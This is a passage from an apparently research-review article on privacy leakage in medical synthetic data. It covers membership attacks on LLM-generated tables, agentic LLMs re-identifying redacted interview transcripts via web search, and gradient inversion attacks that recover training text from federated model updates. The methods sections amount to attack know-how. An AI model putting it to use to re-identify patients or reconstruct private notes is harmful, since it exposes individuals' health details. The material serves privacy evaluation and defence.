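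Selecting the worst runs afterwards exaggerates how bad they are, because some look bad by luck. With 32 rows on each side, random guessing produces an AUC of 0.57 or more about one time in six. Luck could explain GPT-4o mini's 0.60, but not an AUC of 0.97. TabPFN's results are harder to explain than Llama's, because TabPFN predicts whole values rather than one digit at a time. It may be reusing entire values from its examples.

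Leakage fell as the number of examples rose. For Llama, the average AUC was 0.67 with 32 rows, 0.62 with 64 and 0.60 with 128, and the other two generators showed the same pattern. A hospital with 32 patients who share a rare disorder would run the greatest risk in making synthetic rows this way, although it also has the strongest reason to want them.

Ward and colleagues also conclude that leakage grows with model size, but three generators are too few to show that. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4o mini, and TabPFN, which is small enough to run on one graphics processor, leaked more than GPT-4o mini.

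Byun, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Risk In Context*, used the same 35 tables and the same numbers of rows, but compared these generators with four that learn from each table separately. Three of those are neural networks. The fourth, SMOTE, is a much simpler method from 2002 that places each new row somewhere on the line between a real row and one of its nearest neighbours. Byun and colleagues ran 13 membership attacks on every synthetic table, none based on edit distance, and kept the result of the most successful.

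| Generator | Type | AUC of best attack | Members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | Interpolation | 0.83 | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Language model, in-context | 0.67 | 18% |
| TVAE | Neural network | 0.63 | 6% |
| TabPFN v2 | Table model, in-context | 0.62 | 6% |
| TabDiff | Neural network | 0.60 | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | Language model, in-context | 0.59 | 5% |
| CTGAN | Neural network | 0.58 | 4% |

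Keeping only the best result from 13 attacks inflates every figure, since on so few rows at least one attack will usually, by chance, beat guessing. Five per cent of 32 rows is one or two people. The differences among the bottom five generators are therefore too small to rank them, and some of those generators may have leaked almost nothing. SMOTE and Llama clearly leaked. SMOTE's AUC stayed near 0.83 however many rows it had, because each synthetic row lay between two real people's rows.

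A language model isn't always the riskiest choice. Hospitals that use SMOTE to enlarge small groups of patients and treat the results as anonymous take a much larger risk than those that prompt GPT-4o mini. But Llama's results varied so widely between runs that an average from public tables is a poor guide to the risk for one hospital's table.

### Changing the prompt

Byun and colleagues then took the four tables that leaked most and changed one setting at a time in the Llama prompts. They measured leakage for all rows and separately for rare ones, meaning rows with a value found in at most 5% of the data. They also scored how well the synthetic tables preserved each column's distribution and the correlations between columns, where 1 is a perfect match.

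| Setting | AUC of best attack | AUC, rare rows only | Column distributions | Correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (temperature 1.0) | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Batches of 10 rows | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| No summary statistics | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

Smaller batches helped most. The abstract reports a 14-point fall in AUC with over 90% of quality retained, but the table shows an 11-point fall. The column distributions kept about 90% of their score, while the correlations kept only 16%. A readmission model has to learn which test results are associated with a return to hospital, so a table without correlations is nearly useless for training it.

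Summary statistics appear to help by giving the model a description of the whole group to imitate, although leaving them out lowered the risk for rare rows. Changing the temperature barely affected the overall AUC but reduced the risk for rare rows. Byun and colleagues found that smaller batches and lower temperatures pushed the output towards typical values and produced fewer extreme ones. These settings protect the beekeeper mainly by leaving similar patients out of the synthetic table. That may suit a hospital that wants realistic rows for common conditions, but the table would be of little use to someone studying the rare disorder.

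### Fine-tuning on a whole table

A hospital with thousands of rows would normally fine-tune a generator instead of pasting rows into prompts. Ward and colleagues tested fine-tuned generators on five public tables of several hundred to about 46,000 rows, releasing as many synthetic rows as there were real ones. They attacked GReaT and RealTabFormer, two published methods that fine-tune the small language model GPT-2, and versions of RealTabFormer built on newer models from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral.

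RealTabFormer leaked most, with AUCs between 0.59 and 0.70 on the five tables. At a 10% false positive rate, the attack found 17% to 35% of the model's training rows. The other language models mostly scored between 0.50 and 0.60, with one result of 0.64. CTGAN and TVAE scored between 0.48 and 0.51, about the same as guessing. But the edit-distance attack misses other kinds of leakage, and the numerical attacks of Byun and colleagues did better against both CTGAN and TVAE.

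RealTabFormer's synthetic rows were also the most useful. Prediction models trained on them reached an average AUC of 0.92 on real rows, compared with 0.64 for those trained on rows from the version built on Mistral 7B. The Mistral version's low leakage is therefore less reassuring, because it had learned less about the real data. Ward and colleagues suspect that settings chosen for GPT-2 did not suit the newer models.

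These generators also make many more passes through their training data than the text generators in the canary experiments, which made one. GReaT makes 100 passes by default, and RealTabFormer makes up to 1,000, stopping early when it no longer improves. Each extra pass has much the same effect as adding another copy of every row to the training data.

Ward and colleagues trained RealTabFormer on invented tables and found that rows with more digits leaked more. As they added columns of up to ten digits each, the attack improved until a row had about 100 digits. Account numbers, exact timestamps and lab values with four decimal places lengthen a row. A hospital can drop or round most of them before training, with little effect on a readmission model's performance.

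Larger releases leaked more too. Ward and colleagues generated synthetic tables from a quarter to ten times the length of the original. On a table of faults in steel plates, the AUC rose by up to 20 points when the release grew from the original length to ten times that, because every extra row is another chance to repeat a memorised one. *Synth-MIA*, a separate benchmark from the same research group (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found only a small effect when releases grew from one to three times the original length. It covered 48 tables and nine generators, most of them not language models.

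Someone who can query the fine-tuned model has a much easier task. German and colleagues fine-tuned four language models for three passes over collections of tables and attacked the models directly. The best AUC was 0.98 on one collection of Wikipedia tables and 0.72 on census records. They tested whether the model had seen a whole small table or a block of 20 census rows, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those for single rows. The figures still agree with the results for text, where keeping the generator private also removed much of the risk.

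Models built for tables can also memorise training data. In *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026), Capano and Böhler, of the software company SAP, fine-tuned such a model on ten prediction tasks under conditions meant to provoke memorisation, such as repeating identical training examples for up to 500 passes. They detected memorisation in eight tasks, with AUCs of up to 0.67. When they trained on several tables together and varied the examples, as developers normally do, the signs of memorisation nearly vanished. They studied what the model's weights retain, so their results do not show that rows in a prompt are safe.

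### Disturbing the digits

Since the edit-distance attack depends on repeated digits, Ward and colleagues tried two ways of breaking up the repetition.

Their Digit Modifier randomly changes some digits in a finished table. It lowered the attack's success but damaged the data. The values in one test table clustered around 300, so changing a first digit from 3 to 4 produced a number that no real row would contain.

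The other method adjusts a language model's token scores during generation. At each step, the model gives every possible token a score, and a token's probability grows exponentially with its score. The method rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, replaces each rescaled score x with x^(1/t), and converts the results back to the original range. If the scores run from 0 to 20, and a memorised digit scores 20 and another digit scores 10, the memorised digit is about 22,000 times as likely. With t = 2, the lower score rises to 14.1 and the ratio falls to about 350. A larger t makes alternative digits even more likely, but the ranking of tokens never changes, so the model mostly keeps to plausible values.

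Ward and colleagues raised t until the attack's AUC fell below 0.55 or its true-positive rate at a 10% false-positive rate fell below 12.5%. In the worst case, this lowered the AUC from 0.79 to 0.55 and barely changed how closely the synthetic values matched the real distribution. Prediction models trained on the protected rows made larger errors on real data than those trained on unprotected synthetic rows, but the gap stayed roughly stable as the number of rows grew.

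They chose t using the same attack they then used to judge the result, so the test shows only that the method stops that attack. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the defence might get around it, and neither method comes with a proof.

DP-2Stage fine-tunes GPT-2 on tables with DP-SGD. At ε = 10, the added noise kept the edit-distance attack from doing better than chance on most tables, but it also removed the useful information. Prediction models trained on the synthetic rows had an average AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance.

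### Why distance checks miss leaks

Companies that sell synthetic tables, and many researchers, check privacy with the distance to closest record. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, describe the usual version:

1. For each synthetic row, measure the distance to the nearest training row, adding up the differences across all columns.
2. Find the distance that 5% of synthetic rows fall below.
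3. Do the same for a set of held-back real rows.
4. Pass the synthetic table if its figure is at least as large as the held-back one.

The check is meant to ensure that synthetic rows are no closer to the patients' rows than other people's real rows are, but it looks at only one point in the distribution of distances. In a release of 10,000 rows, the 5% mark falls at about the 500th closest row, so the generator could copy 400 patients' rows exactly and still pass. Some organisations also count exact matches, but changing one digit per row would avoid them. An inaccurate generator passes more easily, because most of its rows are unlike anybody's.

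Yao and colleagues generated more than 10,000 synthetic tables from three public datasets, using three older generators, including CTGAN. In seven of the nine combinations of generator and dataset, every table passed a strict version of the distance check that added two further distance checks. They ran membership attacks against 100 unusual people in each dataset. In most combinations, the AUC was at least 0.6 for a large share of these people, and for some it was above 0.8. Where some tables failed the check, the attacks worked equally well on tables that passed and tables that failed. The risk extended beyond unusual people. When they attacked all 1,000 people in one training set, the AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54.

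The most exposed person was the only one in a US census extract whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". CTGAN put that value in the synthetic table in 92% of the runs that included the person's row and in none of the others. Anyone who knew a Dutch resident could have worked out whether the person was in the data by looking for that value. The distance check missed this because native country was only one of 15 columns. The synthetic rows with the Dutch value differed from the person's row in other columns, so they weren't the closest rows to it.

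The same test on two newer generators, which build rows by gradually removing random noise, gave similar results. All 20 synthetic tables passed. In most of them, attackers with only the synthetic data identified more than 5% of members without a false accusation, and those with the model itself identified more than 20%. Each test had only 200 non-members, so the actual rate of false accusations could be about 1%.

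These are strong attacks. For the older generators, the attacker knew which method the data holder had used, had similar records from elsewhere and trained 1,000 copies of the generator for each person targeted. An ordinary thief would be less successful. But a privacy check should detect what a capable attacker could do, and this one did not.

RealTabFormer's training procedure enforces a minimum distance between synthetic and real rows, yet it leaked more than any other fine-tuned generator in *When Tables Leak*. The safeguard uses numerical distance, so row A in the beekeeper's example would satisfy it. RealTabFormer also leaked most in *Synth-MIA*, where the best attacks had an average AUC of 0.59 against it, compared with 0.54 to 0.57 for the other eight generators. In that study, a common variant of the distance check correlated only weakly with the success of the best attack (0.225,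 where 1 would be a perfect match). A score of 0.5 on that variant is supposed to mean no leakage, but all nine generators averaged between 0.74 and 0.77, including one with differential privacy at ε = 1.

Distance checks are still used largely because they need little computation. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) gives the example of a company that releases synthetic versions of a table with billions of rows every week and has no time to train many extra models for an attack. The paper's proposed replacement also starts from distances, but uses them to estimate the chance that a given person was in the data. The 13 attacks in *Synth-MIA* would suit most hospitals better, since nearly all take seconds and none requires retraining the generator.

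Removing synthetic rows that are too close to real ones reduces copying but not other leakage. In *PEG-Tab*, Li, Liu and Khalil (2026) score each synthetic row for how closely it resembles the training data, generate two altered versions and release one of the three, or none if all look risky. Across four generators, including GReaT, the average share of near-copies fell from 7.8% to 2.7% and exact copies disappeared. A membership attack that they had not used to design the method was no less successful than before. They did not run that attack on GReaT, so the method's effect on membership attacks against a language model remains untested.

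### Keeping the rows away from the model

Another approach is to show the language model a description of the table instead of its rows. In *Creation begins with understanding* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a program on the data holder's computer summarises how the columns depend on one another as a set of decision rules. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is given the rules, without the real column names, and writes a Python program that the data holder runs locally to generate synthetic rows. The company that runs the model therefore never receives any patient's row.

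The synthetic table can still leak, because the program fits its sampling steps to the real data. The rules could leak too, if one of them is specific enough to describe a single patient. Li and colleagues add no noise to either. They use the distance to closest record as evidence on memorisation and test re-identification with a separate summary measure, but they report no membership attack.

*CoRTeC* (Nnona, 2026) gives the language model only counts that already satisfy differential privacy. For a census table, the method divides people into 12 groups by education and weekly working hours. For each group, it counts the people, those with a high income and how often each value occurs in every column, then adds random noise to every count before publishing it. In one release, the published number of graduates working 40 hours a week was 762, with noise that typically shifted the figure by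 about 25. A language model, or an ordinary statistical program, then writes rows to match the counts. This step is post-processing, so the hospital could send the counts to any company's model.

At ε = 2, the strongest of four membership attacks on synthetic health-survey rows had an AUC of about 0.52, although the privacy guarantee allowed a much higher one. Synthetic rows were also useful for training prediction models. Nnona trained models on sets of 300 census rows and got an AUC of 0.84 with synthetic rows from Gemini 3.6 Flash, a 2026 Google model, 0.85 with synthetic rows from the statistical program, and 0.84 with real rows.

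The language model was therefore optional. Gemini did better than the statistical program on pairs of columns whose names reveal a connection, such as marital status and family relationship. Overall, it matched pairs of columns slightly more accurately than AIM, an established differentially private method that uses no language model. But the four other language models that Nnona tested did worse than AIM on pairs, and prediction models trained on AIM's rows did slightly better than those trained on Gemini's. A hospital that wants a formal guarantee and plans to train prediction models on such a table has little reason to use a language model.

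Nnona also found that Gemini 3.6 Flash could recite rows of the census table, which is public and appears in many of these experiments. In a test on a public table, a model that learned the held-back rows during its original training may reproduce them as readily as the rows in its prompt, and the attack will seem to fail. A hospital's own table has never been public, so a model could leak more from it than such tests suggest. Nnona gave the model no private rows, so the experiment does not show whether 2026 models still copy them from a prompt as Llama 3.3 did.

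## Attempts to identify people in de-identified and rewritten text

Re-identification requires less prior information than a membership attack and reveals more. A membership attacker needs most of a record, such as a lab printout, and learns only whether a hospital used that record. A neighbour who knows three or four facts about the beekeeper can look for a released note that matches them and read the rest of it. A stranger can start from a note and search the web for the person it describes.

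### What survives the removal of names

The table shows an invented note after two kinds of protection.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Robin Hale, 58, of Aldbrook, seen 14 March. Platelets 812. Missed last visit to get a swarm of bees out of the church tower. Still on anagrelide, as the usual drug caused a rash. Drinking again since the separation. |
| Names, places and dates removed | NAME, 58, of PLACE, seen DATE. Platelets 812. Missed last visit to get a swarm of bees out of the church tower. Still on anagrelide, as the usual drug caused a rash. Drinking again since the separation. |
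| Full paraphrase | A patient in their late fifties attended for review of a high platelet count, having skipped the previous appointment to remove bees from a church. They take a less common medicine because the standard one affected their skin. Since a relationship ended, they have resumed alcohol use. |

Anyone who remembers the swarm can pick out either protected version and learn about the drinking.

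An attacker who never heard about the swarm can combine more ordinary facts. Suppose the five hospitals serve 500,000 people, of whom one in 15 is in their late fifties, one in 1,000 keeps bees and one in 5,000 has the disorder. If these facts are independent, the expected number of people with all three is 500,000 / (15 × 1,000 × 5,000), or about 0.007, so the beekeeper is almost certainly the only person who matches.

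De-identification can miss names. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found only 39% of the names in a collection of nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%.

### Three known facts

The closest comparison of de-identified, rewritten and synthetic text comes from Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*. They used two collections. MedQA contains questions based on the US medical licensing exam, each with a paragraph describing a patient, which they treated as private. WildChat contains real people's conversations with ChatGPT. They protected the records in various ways and ran the same test on each result:

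1. Split each original record into single facts.
2. Give the attacker three of those facts at random, reworded, because an acquaintance would not know the exact text.
3. Find the released record that best matches the three facts.
4. Have a language model judge how fully that record supports each fact in the original.

The final score is the share of the original information that the attacker recovers, with partial credit for partial matches, so a score of 74% does not mean that the attacker identified 74% of patients. Three of the researchers also judged 580 facts by hand, and the model's judgments had a correlation above 0.9 with theirs.

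For the exam patients, usefulness was measured by how often a language model answered the exam question correctly from the protected description. For the chats, it was measured by how closely the release matched the original mix of topics, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is as far off as an even spread across all topics.

| Release | Information recovered, exam patients | Exam questions answered correctly | Information recovered, chats | Topic mix preserved, chats |
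|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 85% | 69% | 85% | 0.92 |
| Identifiers removed by a Microsoft tool | 74% | 67% | 74% | 0.96 |
| Cleaned and paraphrased by GPT-4o | 67% | 67% | 62% | 0.57 |
| Rewritten repeatedly by GPT-4o to hide personal traits | 47% | 62% | 54% | 0.92 |
| Synthetic, ordinary fine-tuning | 48% | 61% | 17% | 0.63 |
| Synthetic, ε = 1,024 | 10% | 42% | 12% | 0.45 |
| Synthetic, ε = 3 | 8% | 41% | 12% | −0.46 |

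Removing identifiers barely reduced what the attacker recovered. The Microsoft tool scored 0.99 out of 1 on a check that counted the identifiers left in the exam patients' descriptions, but the check used the same tool to find them.

The paraphrases weren't much safer. The attacker's search found the right exam patient 92% of the time in the originals, 79% after identifiers were removed and 70% after paraphrasing. For paraphrases, the success rate was 61% when the attacker knew the first three facts in a description, usually age, sex and main complaint, and 80% when the attacker knew the last three, which were often details such as lab results. GPT-4o probably obscured details that looked personal but kept unusual medical ones.

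The synthetic records came from GPT-2, fine-tuned on the private text. For the exam patients, they leaked as much as the best rewriting and were about as useful. For the chats, they leaked much less. In a separate test, Xin and colleagues measured how much an attacker could infer from three facts without any released data, and got 20% for the exam patients and 35% for the chats. An attacker who trusted the best-matching synthetic chat, which gave 17%, would therefore have done worse than one who ignored the release.

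Differential privacy reduced leakage the most, but the model answered fewer exam questions correctly with the resulting synthetic patient descriptions (41% or 42%) than with no description (44%). One synthetic patient was described as being in good general health with no abnormalities on examination, but also as having tenderness throughout the back and limbs. Even ε = 1,024, which is far too large for a meaningful guarantee, had this effect, so the low leakage probably reflects how little the model had learned.

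The usefulness test was hard for differential privacy because each synthetic patient had to fit the exam question of one particular original patient, and differential privacy is designed to keep any one patient's details out of a release. Ramesh and colleagues found a much smaller loss of usefulness when the task needed only patterns that many patients share. Xin and colleagues also tested only one method of fine-tuning with differential privacy, and they acknowledge that newer methods may do better.

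### From a transcript to a name

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about the use of AI at work, with some identifying details removed. Several groups have since used language models with web search to try to identify the people interviewed.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, started with the 125 redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had released. In 24 of them the scientist discussed published work, and Li matched six of those to a specific publication. Some of the publications were dissertations, which have a single author, so the match pointed to one person. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

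Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify the interviewees in 33 of the same 125 interviews. They judged that the model named nine people correctly and two wrongly, and it gave no name for the other 22. Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, tried all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches.

The success rate depends heavily on the denominator. Li's six matches are 25% of the interviews that discuss a publication but 5% of all the scientists, and Wen and Li's 43 are 3.4% of everyone interviewed. These counts could be too low, because nobody can verify a match without public evidence, or too high, because the participants have not confirmed any of the matches.

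Wen and Li avoided this problem by building a test with known answers. They found 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum, collected facts from the web pages those people linked to, and had a model write an interview for each person, with direct identifiers removed. The five best of 15 model set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews. For the six strongest set-ups, 89% to 97% of the names given with high confidence were correct, so an attacker could discard most of the errors by keeping only those names.

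Lermen and colleagues took the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and asked a model to identify the owners. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no name for the rest. In a test that matched LinkedIn profiles to forum accounts, the share of people found fell only from 68% among 1,000 candidates to 55% among 89,000, with nine in ten matches correct. Being one of tens of thousands of patients at a hospital would therefore give limited protection.

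People were easier to identify when there was more text about them. When Lermen and colleagues tried to match two sets of posts by the same film fan, they succeeded for 3% of people whose sets had one film in common and 48% of those whose sets had ten or more. A hospital that releases a patient's sixty notes as one file gives an attacker many more chances to identify the patient than one that releases a single note.

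### Anonymising against a model that searches

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, took 53 of the Anthropic interviews that earlier attacks had traced to a person or a small group, protected them in several ways and attacked them again with three models. They measured the usefulness of the protected interviews by how many links a model could still recover between a person's background and what they reported in the interview.

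| Protection | Interviews identified, of 53 | Information preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Software that removes names and similar identifiers | 26 to 40 | 96% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 97% |
| One rewrite, brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87% |
| Repeated rewriting to hide personal traits | 10 to 12 | 66% |
| AURA, their own method | 0 to 7 | 72% to 76% |
| Random word replacement, ε = 10 per word | 0 | 0% |
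| Random word replacement, ε = 140 per word | 4 to 10 | 59% |

Interviews produced with the detailed instructions, which specified what to preserve as well as what to change, were about twice as easy to identify as those produced with the brief instructions. A hospital that asks a model to hide a patient's identity and keep everything important may also get text that is easier to identify.

AURA uses a model with web search to find which details in an interview could expose the person, then rewrites only those. It had the best balance between privacy and usefulness in this test but has no formal privacy guarantee. If a hospital used it on patient notes, the web searches would send details from those notes outside the hospital.

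Wen and Li tested defences on 143 of their interviews in which at least one model had identified the speaker. The average success rate across 12 attackers fell from 75% to 62% when software masked the names, and to 46% when a model then paraphrased the text. After masking alone, at least one attacker still identified 85% of the people. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered the average to 34%, but some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

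False details would also mislead researchers. In *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks*, Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues (2024) replace each detail with a broader one that remains true, and use a model to check that nobody can easily guess the original. In the beekeeper's note, "anagrelide" might become "a drug that lowers platelet counts". On court cases, this method raised the risk of re-identification by less than one percentage point compared with deleting the details.

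### Public figures, public posts and patients

Most of the people in these studies were easier to find than a typical patient. Wen and Li chose people who had described themselves in public, and they warn that their figures do not estimate the risk to the population. Lermen and colleagues make a similar point about forum users who link to their own LinkedIn pages. An ordinary patient might have no relevant public page for a search to find.

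People in court cases, however, have been hard to identify. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, tried to restore masked details in 127 European human rights cases and then pick out the person concerned from a list of all 127. The right name was among the top ten guesses for 28% of the cases with the details still masked, and for about a third after a model had filled them in using general legal documents, compared with 8% for random guessing. Only an attacker who had the original judgment did much better, at about 60%.

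In *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025), the same two researchers used a newer model that reasons before it answers. It restored 15% of the masked details exactly using general documents and 57% using the original judgments. The model is still small, so these figures probably understate what the best current models could do.

A model may also recognise a person from its original training data, in which case a successful attack shows little about the released text. The studies control for this to different degrees:

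- Wen and Li ran the same models with and without web search. Three openly available models named 15% to 28% of the people without searching, so a substantial part of their success came from memory.
- Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave models no web access and asked them to match a few of a person's film ratings, with errors added, to one of 1,000 anonymous rating histories from Netflix. Knowing who the customers were would not help. With only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right history 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for an older specialised method, but Claude 4.5 managed only 53%.
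- Li attacked the Anthropic interviews within a day of their release, so the models could not have learned the transcripts, although they may have known the scientists' papers.
- Lermen and colleagues have only indirect evidence. Their attacks improved when the models reasoned for longer, which suggests that the models were not just remembering.
- Xin and colleagues measured what the three known facts reveal without any release, but they did not test whether the models had seen the public exam questions before.

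None of these studies attacked real patients' notes. Charpentier and Lison came closest, with 298 synthetic notes about 85 invented patients, so no model could have learned about them beforehand. Their attack restored 18% of the masked details with no background documents and 42% when it had access to the other notes in the collection, including others about the same patients. Picking out the patient was also easier than in the court cases, but Charpentier and Lison suspect that the artificial notes contained accidental clues.

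A patient's fame matters less if the attacker knows them. Ko and colleagues selected 40 anonymous search histories, published by the internet company AOL in 2006, that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. A model with web search identified ten of the people. A neighbour or colleague would already know a patient's job or interests, so for an ordinary patient, the attacker in Xin and colleagues' study, who knows three facts, is a more realistic threat than a stranger with a search engine.

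### Text with no single original

Each rewritten note comes from one original, so anyone who matches it to a person can assume that everything else in it is about that person too. The same is true of synthetic text when each document describes one real person. A model wrote all of Wen and Li's interviews, but each described one real person, and the best models named nearly half of those people.

Sampling from a fine-tuned generator breaks the link between a record and a single patient. A synthetic note about a 58-year-old beekeeper who drinks and has a high platelet count may take the beekeeping from one patient and the drinking from hundreds of others, so a neighbour who reads it cannot conclude that the real beekeeper drinks. Xin and colleagues could not calculate how often their attacker found the correct synthetic record, because no synthetic record corresponded to a particular patient.

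The 48% that Xin and colleagues reported for synthetic exam patients is hard to interpret. Patients with the same illness share many symptoms, and the study had no held-back patients to show how much of the match came from that similarity alone.

They also prompted the generator with each patient's exam question and answer, so every synthetic patient still had a counterpart among the originals. The chats had no such prompts, which may explain much of the gap between 48% and 17%. A hospital that prompts its generator with only a medical specialty is closer to the chats, while one that uses a detailed summary of each patient is close to rewriting.

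A generator can expose someone who is unique in the data, like the Dutch resident in the census table, even without a one-to-one link. If only the beekeeper's notes mention bees, and eighteen of twenty synthetic notes about bees also mention drinking, the neighbour has good reason to believe that the beekeeper drinks. If the release contains only one such note, the drinking could have come from anyone's notes, but the neighbour may believe it anyway. Models make similar mistakes. In Wen and Li's tests, when the right person appeared in the search results but the model did not choose them, it named somebody else 82% of the time.

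## Attacks on the model updates that federated clients send

In federated learning, hospitals send model updates, which are long lists of numbers, instead of notes, table rows or generated text. In an attack called gradient inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct the notes from these numbers. On text, gradient inversion used to recover little more than fragments, but since 2024 it has recovered whole batches word for word.

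### Why an update contains its inputs

In the simplest form of federated learning, each hospital computes the gradient for one batch of its notes and sends it to the server, which averages the gradients and takes one training step. Hospitals usually take many steps on their own, then send the total change in the weights. The simple version is easier to analyse, and most attacks start from it.

A gradient depends on the notes very directly. Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers, which multiply their inputs by a table of weights. Let X hold the inputs to such a layer, with one row of numbers for each token in the batch, and let W be the weights, so that the output is XW. The gradient for W is then

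G = Xᵀ · E,

where E is the error signal, which gives the effect of each output on the model's error. Each column of G is a weighted sum of the rows of X. The server knows neither X nor E. But it has G, and it knows which row of numbers belongs to each token in the vocabulary, because that list is part of the model.

Suppose each token has only three numbers, and a hospital's batch contains two tokens, "bees" (1, 0, 2) and "platelets" (0, 1, 1). The layer has two outputs, and the error signal is (1, −1) for "bees" and (2, 1) for "platelets". The two columns of the gradient are

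1·(1, 0, 2) + 2·(0, 1, 1) = (1, 2, 4)

−1·(1, 0, 2) + 1·(0, 1, 1) = (−1, 1, −1).

The server sees only (1, 2, 4) and (−1, 1, −1). In both, the third number is twice the first plus the second, which defines a plane that must contain every token in the batch. "Bees" lies in this plane, since 2·1 + 0 = 2, and so does "platelets", since 2·0 + 1 = 1. "Asthma", at (1, 1, 1), does not, because 2·1 + 1 is 3, not 1. The server has found out which of the three words the hospital used without learning the error signal.

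The test fails if the batch also contains a third token outside the plane, because the columns can then point in any direction in the three-dimensional space and every word in the vocabulary passes. Real models represent each token with hundreds or thousands of numbers, and this count is called the model's width. As long as the batch has fewer tokens than the width, a wrong token almost never passes.

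### Recovering whole batches

*DAGER* (2024) introduced the first attack to recover whole batches of text exactly, and it applies this test twice. The attacker is a server that follows the rules of federated learning but studies the updates it receives. It first finds which tokens are in the batch by testing every token in the vocabulary against the gradient of the first attention layer, where tokens begin to influence each other. It then builds sentences from left to right. For each possible next token, it calculates what the sentence so far, with that token added, would feed into the second attention layer and tests the result against that layer's gradient. A token fails if it is in the wrong place or comes from another sentence in the batch.

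The attack can rebuild text from left to right because, in models like GPT-2 and Llama, the numbers computed for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. In one example, the attack was run on GPT-2, which has a width of 768, with a batch of 32 sentences and 391 tokens. The first test cut roughly 50,000 possible opening tokens to fewer than 300, and the second left exactly the 32 correct ones.

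The table gives the overlap between the recovered and original words for batches of film reviews. A score of 100 means the attack recovered every word.

| Reviews in the batch | GPT-2 (width 768) | Llama-2 7B (width 4,096) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100 | 100 |
| 32 | 98 | 100 |
| 64 | 3 | 98 |
| 128 | 0 | 99.7 |

The attack on Llama-2 also scored above 99 at 128 sentences on a second collection and 98 on a third. Scores for pairs of neighbouring words were almost as high, so the recovered word order was right too. With GPT-2, the attack recovered nearly all the text until the batch outgrew the model's width, and almost none after that. A larger model is therefore more exposed to this attack, because it has more room to keep the tokens apart.

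The attacker needs no examples of similar text and does not have to guess what the notes might say. The attack also works when the hospitals are training a classifier instead of a text generator. Most of the tests used models learning to classify reviews as positive or negative, a task similar to predicting whether a patient will be readmitted within a month. If the readmission model is a fine-tuned language model that reads the notes, its updates can expose them.

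The reviews were short, typically under 30 words. A discharge note might have 500 tokens, and only eight such notes fit within a width of 4,096. The attack also did worse on BERT, an older type of model that reads a whole sentence at once, so it can't check any word before the rest are in place. With eight sentences, the attack recovered between 37% and 74% of the words, depending on the dataset.

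### Longer texts and partial training

Later attacks targeted the conditions that DAGER depends on. Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, tested their attack on long film reviews of up to 512 tokens. It also begins by shortlisting tokens, but it then writes many candidate reviews, calculates the gradient each would have produced, and looks for a small set whose gradients add up to the observed one. This last step uses much more of the update than the single-layer test does. On GPT-J-6B, an open model as wide as Llama-2 7B, they report an overlap score of 76 for 16 reviews, compared with 32 for DAGER. They label these scores inconsistently, so it is unclear whether the scores measure overlap in word pairs or in longer matching sequences, but the gap is wide either way.

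Hospitals would often fine-tune only a small part of a large model to save computing and bandwidth. LoRA, which several of the earlier experiments used, trains a pair of narrow matrices alongside each frozen table of weights. Adapters are small extra layers inserted into a frozen model. Both methods shrink the update. *FEDSPY-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) presents an attack on these smaller updates. The attack adjusts made-up inputs until their gradient resembles the real one, keeps them close to the plane (or its higher-dimensional equivalent) that the gradient defines, and then works out the order of the words. The table shows the percentage of words it recovered from batches of four short sentences.

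| Model | All weights trained | LoRA variant | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92 | 73 | 50 |
| GPT-2 | 94 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama-2 7B | 97 | 56 | 41 |

Recovery of neighbouring word pairs fell further, to between 30% and 42% under partial training. The order of the models also reversed, with the largest now the least exposed. This is probably because a LoRA update can reveal no more directions than its rank, which is the number of columns in its narrow matrices. If the rank is 16 and the batch has 60 tokens, the update contains only 16 blends of the 60, and a single token will generally not pass the test. *DAGER* reports 94% to 95% recovery under LoRA with a rank of 256. A hospital that uses LoRA with a low rank gets some protection without adding a defence, although the attacker may still recover half the words.

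Meerza and colleagues were also the only ones to use real clinical text, from a public collection of intensive-care records. Their attack on GPT-2 recovered 77% of the words and 70% of the word pairs from batches of 16 notes, but only about 20% of the words from batches of 64 or 128. In one example, using BERT and a batch of four notes, the attack recovered all but the last letter of a newborn's name, along with the baby's sex, full-term birth and admission to intensive care. It garbled the reason for the admission, a suspected infection, but someone who knew the family could still have identified the baby from the other details.

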